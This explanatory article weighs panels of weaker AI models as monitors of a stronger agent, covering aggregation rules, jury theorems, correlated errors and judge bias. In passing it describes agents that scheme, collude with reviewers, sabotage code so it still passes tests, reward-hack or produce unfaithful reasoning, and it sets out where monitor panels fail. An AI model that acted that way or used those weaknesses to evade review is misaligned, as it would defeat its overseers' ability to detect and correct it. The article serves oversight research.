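# Panels of weaker AI models as reviewers of a stronger agent: the case for and against

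## What is a panel of weaker AI reviewers, and why propose one?

A panel of AI reviewers is a group of AI models that read the work of another AI system and together decide whether something is wrong with it. That system is usually an agent, a language model that acts on its own over many steps, for example by running commands, writing code or browsing the web. In the version that matters most for safety, the agent is more capable than any of its reviewers. Each reviewer scores a piece of work, a fixed rule combines the scores into one decision, and doubtful cases go to a stronger model or a person. Many researchers call these reviewers "monitors" or "judges".

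### More work than people can read

People can no longer read everything that agents produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes to AI review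 and automatic approval.

Logs are harder to review than code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read them (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

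*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two problems for human reviewers. An agent may act faster than a person can review, or it may work outside the reviewer's expertise. The research field that deals with these problems is called scalable oversight, and each of its two standard definitions emphasizes one of them. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about making good use of limited human oversight, while Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm people long before difficulty does. If they are right, that helps the case for weaker reviewers, because a cheap model that reads about as well as a competent engineer could plausibly handle the volume. It is much less clear that such a model could review work the engineer could not follow.

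The field's early proposals were more elaborate than a panel. In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Iterated amplification builds the answer to a hard question out of answers to easier ones. In recursive reward modelling, models that have learned human preferences help train more capable successors. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab running such protocols in production. But companies, outside organisations and governments already use plain AI reviewers during training, evaluation and deployment, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026).

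### One action on its way through a panel

Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a slow data-loading program. It proposes removing a check for corrupted records, which makes the program faster. Three reviewers receive the change.

The designer must first decide what the reviewers see. They may see only the agent's actions (its commands and edits), or its finished output as well, or also its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In this example, the edit alone looks like tidy optimisation, but the reasoning might include a remark that nobody will miss the check. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have. In *Monitoring Monitorability*,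 reviewers that could read the chain of thought outperformed reviewers that saw only actions. The paper also reports that a weak reviewer watching a strong agent did better with more computation per case, and that it improved faster with extra computation when it could read the agent's reasoning.

A reviewer can read an action before it takes effect and block it if necessary, or it can read the record afterwards. In March, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described a system of the second kind. After each session of OpenAI's own coding agents, a model read the agent's tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people.

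Each reviewer then gives a suspicion score. The simplest way to get one is to ask for a number from 0 to 10. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, who tested small models at spotting deliberate backdoors in code, asked for a YES or NO and computed the score from the model's raw preference for each word:

score = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next word before it turns those numbers into probabilities. Jha used logits because weak models often fail to produce a usable number when asked for one, and because whole-number scores create many ties.

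The panel then has to combine the scores, and the aggregation rule alone can determine whether it flags the change. Suppose the reviewers score the dropped check at 20, 35 and 90 out of 100, and the threshold for a flag is 40. A majority vote lets the change through because only one score is above 40. If the panel averages the scores, it flags the change because the average is about 48. It also flags the change if one reviewer's flag is enough. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests this last rule by accepting database code only when every judge accepts it.

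OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a full chain for escalating flagged cases. Activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally people. These stages run in sequence rather than voting together like a jury, and each looks more thoroughly at the cases the previous one escalated. A panel can serve as any stage, and disagreement among its members can trigger escalation. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the majority verdict is the answer, and a split vote sends the case on for more computation.

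Some designs also rotate the reviewers, varying which ones see each piece of work, on a schedule or at random. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates judges through the items of a benchmark so that no single judge's habits determine the ranking.

### The measures, on 100 actions

Imagine that the panel reviews 100 actions and that somebody later establishes which of them were bad.

| | Panel flags | Panel lets through | Total |
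|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All actions | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of all actions that are bad, is 10%. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of bad actions that the panel flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. People reading the flagged cases will care most about the share of flags that are real, here 8 of 17. That share depends heavily on the base rate. If one action in a thousand were bad, the same panel would produce more than a hundred false alarms for every bad action it caught.

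Lowering the threshold might catch 9 of the 10 bad actions but raise the false alarms to 27. Researchers use AUROC to compare reviewers without fixing a threshold. There are 900 ways to pair one of the 10 bad actions with one of the 90 harmless ones, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the bad action has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. But AUROC also gives credit for correct ordering far down the list, among actions nobody will check. Partial AUC counts only the range of low false alarm rates. With a limit of 10%, it is the average detection rate over all the thresholds that flag at most 9 of the 90 harmless actions. Jha uses this scale, on which guessing scores 0.05.

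Calibration is how well a reviewer's scores match real frequencies. If a reviewer gives 20 actions a 30% chance each of being bad, about six of them should turn out bad. Calibration also means setting a threshold using cases with known answers, which is a necessary step. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that models misjudge their own accuracy, and that of two different-sized models in the same family, one can overestimate its accuracy while the other underestimates it. Models also differ widely in how readily they hand a case to a person.

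Two more measures, error correlation and the effective number of votes, describe the panel as a group. Suppose each of three reviewers misses two of the ten bad actions. If their misses are independent, any two reviewers will both miss a given bad action only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If all three miss the same two actions, their errors are correlated, and three votes on those actions are no more informative than one. The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent reviewers that would provide as much information as the panel. For a panel of three whose members always err together, that number is one.

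### Weaker or narrower, in training or in use

People who propose such panels often don't distinguish weaker reviewers from narrower ones. A weaker reviewer, such as a small general-purpose model, is less capable than the agent at nearly all tasks. A narrower reviewer looks for a single kind of fault, such as leaked passwords, and may well be better at that than the agent. Even among general-purpose models, which one is weaker depends on the task. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the worst at judging whether a summary was complete.

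When a panel reviews an agent in use, its verdict decides whether a single action goes ahead, while in training the verdict becomes the reward and the agent changes to earn more of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the work on scalable oversight concerns training signals, but that the overseer of a model in use often has to accept or reject a single answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies training, using a weak judge to label a stronger model's answers.

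A reviewer's quirks do more damage in training, because the agent learns them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes training one small model on health questions, separately with each of five judges using the same scoring rubric. The resulting models scored from 0.296 to 0.339. With several judges, the answers also became much longer. With one judge, full training produced answers averaging 2,930 characters, while a lighter training method reached practically the same score with 1,058. Such padding is similar to reward hacking but milder. In reward hacking, a model scores well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The paper also reports experiments with groups of judges, which either averaged the judges' ratings or discarded cases on which they disagreed.

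Using reviews to train an agent can also weaken later review. If developers reward or punish what an agent writes in its chain of thought, the text may become a poorer guide to what the agent is doing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges this risk in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), but leaves open that such training might be worthwhile.

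### The case for a panel

Cost is the reason with the clearest numbers behind it, and they come from an experiment about grading chatbots. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On right-or-wrong questions the panel voted; where judges gave scores from 1 to 5 it averaged. The researchers measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

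κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel's lead was smaller on two other sets, at 0.906 to 0.841 and 0.867 to 0.830. On the last of these, Haiku, a member of the panel, scored slightly higher alone than the panel did. The panel cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4. It also showed less favouritism. As sole judge, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the chatbots, while human voters had ranked it fourth.

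This result prompted much of the later interest, but it supports less than its reputation suggests. For the factual questions, the judges were given the correct answer. Verga and colleagues call the job "essentially a fuzzy string matching exercise", and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. They did not test mathematics or reasoning. A judge with an answer key can be less capable than the system it grades, but a reviewer of a capable agent seldom has a key. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges on recordings of agents operating computers, is closer to the real task. In that study, a majority vote of the three best judges beat the best single judge by about a point, at several times the cost.

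Another reason to use a panel is that different models may miss different things, as the uneven strengths in *Who Judges the Judge?* suggest. If they do, adding a second reviewer is more useful than having the first one check again. Jha makes a related argument about robustness, describing a lone monitor as an obvious single point of failure because nothing else would catch what it misses.

The last reason is specific to safety. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual framing, in which a weaker but "trusted" judge oversees a powerful but "untrusted" model. The weaker model is called "trusted" in the hope that it is less able to scheme, that is, to pursue its own aims while appearing to cooperate. It would then also be bad at colluding with the agent or with other reviewers to undermine the review. A weak model might still have bad aims, but the argument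 is that it could not do much about them without somebody noticing.

### Able enough to see, simple enough to trust

A reviewer must be both safe to rely on and able to see faults, but the lack of ability that makes it safe can also keep it from seeing them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists these requirements as separate claims for outside evaluators to test: that a developer's monitors would detect a rogue agent inside the company, and that the monitors are trusted. Evidence for either claim tends to count against the other, because a reviewer that can follow subtle sabotage probably understands enough to commit it.

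Developers have so far mostly chosen capable reviewers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models commonly review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that the reviewer is typically another frontier agent. The Hugging Face investigation showed a drawback of this choice. In a passage that Hall and Thompson reproduce, METR's staff warned that their conclusions might not hold if the AI agents doing the analysis were deceptive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, raises the same worry about whole companies, whose staff may struggle to verify the oversight they have handed to AI.

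People want AI where their own judgment is unreliable, but they need that same judgment to tell whether the AI is reliable. Recchia and colleagues call this a dependency trap. A panel of weaker models is meant to ease this problem. People would only have to vouch for models simple enough to test thoroughly, and the number of reviewers would make up for what each one lacks. This works to the extent that the reviewers fail on different cases. Independently trained models can share a misconception, as *LLMs as a Jury* found on parts of a set of difficult science questions. When they do, the panel confidently agrees on a wrong answer, and that agreement gives no reason to escalate.

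## What can several reviewers do that one cannot?

The oldest argument for a panel is the French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the first and simplest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. It concerns questions with two possible answers. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors make their errors independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

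For an odd number n of jurors, each right with probability p, Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, write the majority's chance of being right as

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where i runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i jurors are right. Take nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time. Exactly five of them are right in 17.2% of cases, six in 26.7%, seven in 26.7%, eight in 15.6% and all nine in 4.0%. The sum is 90.1%. Three such reviewers would reach 78% and twenty-one would reach 97%.

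By the same formula, a panel of poor reviewers does worse than one poor reviewer. If each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 27% of the time. This matters even when average accuracy looks fine, because the reviewers can still be poor on some of the cases. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that accuracy averaged over a benchmark is not the same as the p for a particular case. Suppose the nine reviewers are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the cases and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 70%, but the majority is now right only about 80% of the time. A huge panel would do worse still, at 75%, because it would get every easy case right and every hard case wrong.

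Averaging ability over reviewers is less of a problem. Arrhenius and Markström show that the theorem still holds for jurors of unequal ability as long as their average ability stays above one half, and that for a given average, the majority is least accurate when all jurors are equally able. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, the average is the same, but the majority is always right because the two accurate jurors outvote the third whenever it is wrong.

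A panel also has to beat a single reviewer that gets the panel's whole budget. Arrhenius and Markström model a committee whose members start at 50% accuracy and improve steadily with time spent. If the full budget brings one member to 80%, a third of it brings each of three members to 60%, and their majority is right 65% of the time. In this model, three members must learn more than twice as fast as one working alone to come out ahead. The assumption of steady improvement puts panels at a disadvantage, though. If a third of the budget brought each member to 75%, their majority would be right 84% of the time.

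### Choosing a rule for the flags

Condorcet counted all errors alike, but a missed act of sabotage and a false alarm have very different consequences. Suppose three independent reviewers each have a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Rule for flagging | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Misses per 1,000 bad actions | False alarms per 10,000 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
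| One reviewer alone | 90% | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 2.97% | 1 | 297 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 28 | 3 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 271 | 0.01 |

Under "any flag", an action gets through only if all three reviewers clear it. The probability of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%, for a bad action and 0.99³, or about 97%, for a harmless one. Under "two of three", the detection rate is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%.

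A two-of-three vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the lone reviewer. One reviewer can move its threshold to reduce one kind of error, but only by increasing the other. The clearest advantage of a panel is that three independent reviewers can reduce both at once.

Acting on any single flag suits an early stage of review, where a miss could be disastrous and a flag only sends the case to another model for a closer look. Requiring two flags out of three suits a stage where acting on a flag stops work or takes up a person's time. Requiring all three makes sense mainly when the result triggers something drastic, such as automatically cancelling a long job.

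Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, base this choice on the odds that an action is bad, multiplied by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The higher this product, the stricter the best rule. With the numbers in the table, "any flag" beats "two of three" when the product exceeds about 1.09. If one action in a thousand is bad, a miss has to be roughly 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is hard to reach for a formatting error but not for stolen credentials.

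Li and Hai also tested the idea on votes from 28 language models, which judged factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs, and answers that might be popular misconceptions. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the cases, chose voting thresholds for various error penalties, and measured the resulting loss on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold based on the penalties, while assuming that the models erred independently, reduced this to 52.50. Allowing for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77. So a designer who has only a set of cases with known answers can get most of the gain without a good estimate of correlation.

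### When reviewers share their errors

Every figure in the table assumes that the reviewers are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence is in fundamental tension with competence, and that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises. For AI reviewers, the tension arises because competent reviewers draw on the same evidence, so when that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them.

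A simple model of shared error comes from Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models*. In a share r of cases, all k reviewers succeed or fail together. In the rest they are independent. If each one misses a bad action with probability q, then

chance that all miss = r q + (1 − r) qᵏ

In this model, r is also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. With three reviewers, q = 10% and r = 0.2, the "any flag" rule misses 21 bad actions in a thousand, compared with 1 if the errors were independent. "Two of three" misses 42, compared with 28. Even an unlimited number of reviewers would miss 20.

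The effective number of votes expresses this loss in a single figure. To derive it, record each reviewer's error on a case as 1 if the reviewer is wrong and 0 if not. Suppose every reviewer's errors have the same variance v, and that r is the average correlation between pairs. The share of the k reviewers who are wrong then has variance

[k v + k(k − 1) r v] / k² = v [1 + (k − 1) r] / k

For m independent reviewers, the same variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

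m = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The number of effective votes, m, equals the number of reviewers, k, when the correlation r is 0, and falls to one when r is 1. Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 provide about 3.5 effective votes, and a hundred provide 4.8. As k grows, m approaches 1/r, so at this correlation a panel can never provide more than five effective votes, however many reviewers are added. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrowed the formula from survey sampling, where people who live on the same street tend to give similar answers, and found that nine leading models provided two effective votes.

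Li and Hai show how the ceiling affects accuracy. In their model each reviewer's judgment of a case is a weighted sum of a shared component, such as how innocent the case looks, and a private one. More reviewers average out the private components and leave the shared one untouched. For reviewers who are each right with probability p > ½, the error of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

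where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' underlying judgments. (It is higher than r, the correlation between their errors, because a right-or-wrong verdict discards detail.) If p is 80% and ρ is 0.2, the error falls from 20% to 3%. If ρ is 0.6, close to the average Li and Hai measured between openly available models from different families, it falls only to about 14%.

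### When every reviewer is wrong

The average correlation between reviewers' errors leaves much undetermined, including how often all of them are wrong on the same case. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong half the time, and no two reviewers' errors are correlated. At least three quite different panels fit this description.

| | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority wrong |
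|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Panel B (independent) | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Panel C | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

In panels A and C, a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of the first two reviewers is wrong. In panel A, the third reviewer is wrong if exactly one of the first two is wrong, and otherwise right. In panel C, the third is wrong if the first two are both right or both wrong, and otherwise right. In both panels, knowing whether one reviewer is wrong gives no information about either of the others, but knowing this for two reviewers determines whether the third is wrong.

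The formula gives all three panels three effective votes, but their performance depends on the voting rule. Panel A is ideal under "any flag", because at least one reviewer always notices a bad action, but it does very badly under majority vote. Panel C is the best of the three under majority vote and the worst under "any flag". Pairwise correlations don't show how often the whole panel fails, so a developer has to count those failures on known bad cases.

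Pairwise correlations between reviewers do guarantee a minimum accuracy for the majority, but a low one. Arrhenius and Markström cite a 1992 result by Krishna Ladha that the majority is right with probability at least d²/(σ² + d²). Here d = n(p̄ − ½), n is the number of reviewers, p̄ is their average accuracy, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. For nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, the minimum is 40%. If the correlation arises as in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' model, where the reviewers are all right or all wrong together in a fifth of cases, the actual probability is 86%.

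When every model is wrong, differences between their wrong answers can still reveal the failure, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes. This doesn't work when reviewers answer only "fine" or "bad", because there is only one wrong verdict, so a panel that is entirely wrong is always unanimous.

If reviewers err independently, each is right with probability p, and bad and harmless actions are equally common, Sasahara and colleagues' formula makes a unanimous panel of k right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵏ), where q = 1 − p. With reviewers who are right 70% of the time, this is 93% for a panel of three and 99.95% for a panel of nine. Correlated errors can make it much lower. Li and Hai point out that if errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can even be a weaker sign of quality than a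 near-unanimous vote. In an extreme example, five reviewers each approve 80% of harmless actions independently, but they always vote together on bad actions and approve a quarter of them. Exactly four approvals then prove that an action is harmless, because the reviewers never split on a bad one, while five approvals are only 1.3 times as likely for a harmless action as for a bad one.

The margin of a vote also indicates how reliable the majority is. Sasahara and colleagues consider fourteen independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Two reviewers who agree with each other are just as reliable as that 8-to-6 majority, because only the margin matters under these assumptions. Escalating narrow votes is therefore sensible, but a large panel would escalate too often if it did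 so for every visible disagreement. With twenty reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two reviewers dissent in 61% of cases.

### Checking again until enough reviewers approve

A panel can also reject an answer and have the model try again. Watts and Sokol describe one such method, repeated checking with regeneration, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. A model produces an answer and n reviewers vote on it. If fewer than k approve, the model produces a new answer, and this repeats until one passes. The reviewers are copies of a single model and differ only because of randomness in text generation.

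Let b be the share of first attempts that are bad. Let B* and G* be the chances that a bad and a good answer, respectively, collect at least k approvals. The share of accepted answers that are bad is

b B* / (b B* + (1 − b) G*)

Watts and Sokol tested this on a mathematics problem where GPT-4o-mini abandoned its correct answer in 62 of 100 attempts when a user insisted on a wrong one. A single reviewer approved 73% of the good answers and 21% of the bad ones. With six reviewers, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, close to the predicted 15.5%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. (According to the paper, an answer needed four approvals to be accepted, but its formula gives 15.5% with three approvals and under 4% with four.) In a second test, a customer service bot revealed a password in 22% of unchecked replies and 3.2% of accepted ones.

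The larger claim is that failures fall exponentially as spending rises. If all bad answers were equally convincing, each tenfold reduction in failures on the mathematics problem would cost an extra 3.8 times the price of one unchecked answer. But some bad answers are more convincing than others, and those get through. When Watts and Sokol allowed for this, the extra cost rose to 9.9 times that price, and they estimated that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times that price. They extrapolated the last figure from a small sample of answers, which could easily have missed a rare and very convincing bad one.

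The proof requires that the answer reviewers approve most often, of all those the model might produce, is safe. As n grows, with k rising in proportion, every other answer's chance of passing shrinks exponentially relative to that one's. If the most-approved answer is bad, adding reviewers therefore makes it nearly certain to be the answer selected. Watts and Sokol found that the condition held in both tests, but they acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee it when the number of possible answers is enormous. It looks especially doubtful for a capable agent, which can produce convincing work that its reviewers don't understand. Making the votes independent doesn't remove the problem, because the condition concerns what reviewers approve on average.

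### When a weak committee can match a stronger model

Sunkaraneni and colleagues ask when many calls to a weak model can do the work of a strong one. In their system, the weak model proposes k possible next steps, critics reject the steps with visible faults, and comparators judge the survivors in pairs to pick a winner. The process then repeats from the new position. Their guarantee needs the following conditions:

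- Coverage: at every point, at least one way of prompting the model has some minimum chance of proposing a sound next step.
- Identifiability: critics never reject a sound step and reject an unsound one with probability at least β, while comparators prefer a sound step to an unsound one with probability at least ½ + σ.
- Progress: each sound step brings the task closer to completion, so that at most L steps are necessary.

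They also assume that the separate calls are independent once the task and its current state are fixed. With m critics per proposal and c comparator votes per pair, the chance of failing the whole task is at most

L × [B + R + k² e^(−βm − 2cσ²)]

B is the share of situations in which the model has no chance of proposing a sound step, however often it is asked. R is the chance of failing to draw a sound step in the other situations, and it shrinks as k grows. The last term is the risk of choosing badly. Suppose there are eight proposals, critics who catch half of the unsound steps, and comparators who are right 70% of the time. With 10 critics and 25 comparator votes, the last term is about 6%. Doubling both numbers lowers it to about 0.005% but doesn't change B.

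Coverage alone can't provide identifiability. If one of a hundred possible actions is secretly bad and a model picks among them at random, it acts well 99% of the time. But its behaviour looks the same whichever action is bad, so watching it gives a critic no grounds for rejecting any particular action. Something else has to separate good from bad, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a reviewer that has learned to tell the difference.

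The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems scored by hidden tests. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, solved 67.0%. With eight attempts and a committee of nano calls choosing among them, it solved 76.4%, matching Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, though GPT-5.5 alone solved 82.6%. A perfect selector would have reached 79.0%, so the committee recovered about 78% of the possible gain. Critics worked best as a loose filter, but the difference was only two problems: dropping only the patches that none of five critics approved gave 76.4%, while requiring all five to approve gave 76.0%.

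On the remaining 21% of problems, none of the eight attempts was correct, so no amount of voting could have helped. *Agentic Systems as Boosting* (Galanti et al., 2026) concludes that once selection is this good, "the productive move is not more votes" but a more capable or more varied set of proposers.

This result is encouraging for weak models that solve problems together, but a panel reviewing a stronger agent has a different task. It usually judges a single piece of work, with no alternatives to compare, and the agent may have designed that work to look sound. The mathematics of coverage still applies if correct flags replace sound proposals. Under "any flag", B becomes the share of bad actions that none of the reviewers can recognise, and the detection rate can't rise above 1 − B however many times they look. Identifiability is harder to carry over. Running a program can show that a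 patch fixes a bug, but a patch that also quietly removes a safeguard may pass all the ordinary tests, and the panel must then rely only on its members' judgment.

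## How independent are the models that would review?

The nine models that Kohli found to be worth only two effective votes came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and counted the most common human label as correct. Two of the datasets use a standard test of language understanding, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two chatbot answers.

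To predict how well independent judges would have done, Kohli estimated how often each judge made each kind of mistake, separately for items on which people largely agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. Kohli then simulated each judge's votes independently, using those rates.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Predicted accuracy if independent | Panel's actual accuracy | Best single judge |
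|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the three language datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on less than 0.1%. Of the nine judges' 319 unanimous answers, 29 (9%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

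More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error patterns from the votes alone. The better of these closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. Another method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. No weighting can help when all nine judges are wrong, because there is no correct vote to favour. On MNLI, removing a single judge made the panel more accurate in six of nine cases, by up to 1.3 points.

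People did better on the same measure. Kohli estimated that ten human labellers provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison favours people, though, because the correct answer is defined as the one most of the 100 labellers chose. If most people share a misconception about an item, it counts as the correct answer, and a judge that avoids it is marked wrong. The estimate also comes from labels drawn at random from each item's total, rather than from the same ten people across the dataset.

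All four tests use short items with a fixed set of answers, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ in code review or open-ended work. It could be lower for agent transcripts if reviewers overlook different passages in a very long record, or higher if they all accept the same plausible explanation from the agent.

### The same mistakes in larger samples

Kohli's panel was small, but much larger samples of models show the same tendency. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's with 349 models and Helm with 71. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where chance alone would produce a match a third of the time, and 42% on HuggingFace, where the chance rate was 13%. They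 also found correlated errors among 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. According to their regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models.

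A whole panel can fail at once more often than the correlations between pairs of its models would predict. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted such failures for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

When Chen set 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right, but without the options there were ten that no model got right. Lucky guesses probably account for much of the difference, since among dozens of models choosing from four options, one will usually guess correctly. A guess is even more likely to be right in a yes-or-no review. Some reviewer will often flag a bad action by chance, but a panel that depends on such flags will also flag many harmless actions.

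Even so, different models are more independent than copies of one model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities. Thirty answers from one model contained about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. At the correlation they measured between different models, answers from thirty different models would contain only as much as 1.65 independent answers.

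### When a reviewer shares the agent's mistakes

Reviewers also need to be independent of the agent. A reviewer that would have made the agent's mistake is likely to approve it, and extra votes won't help if the whole panel resembles the agent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models are, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It starts from multiple-choice questions on which each model gives every option a probability. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA discounts agreement that would happen anyway, in this case between two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the models give the correct option average probabilities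 a₁ and a₂, and each question has n options, then

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions have an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than their accuracy implies.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to thousands of difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, because a good model deserves high marks and also tends to resemble a good judge. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine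 judges. Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially models related to the judge, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also understated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake. A panel of weaker reviewers would often make this second error and flag good work as faulty.

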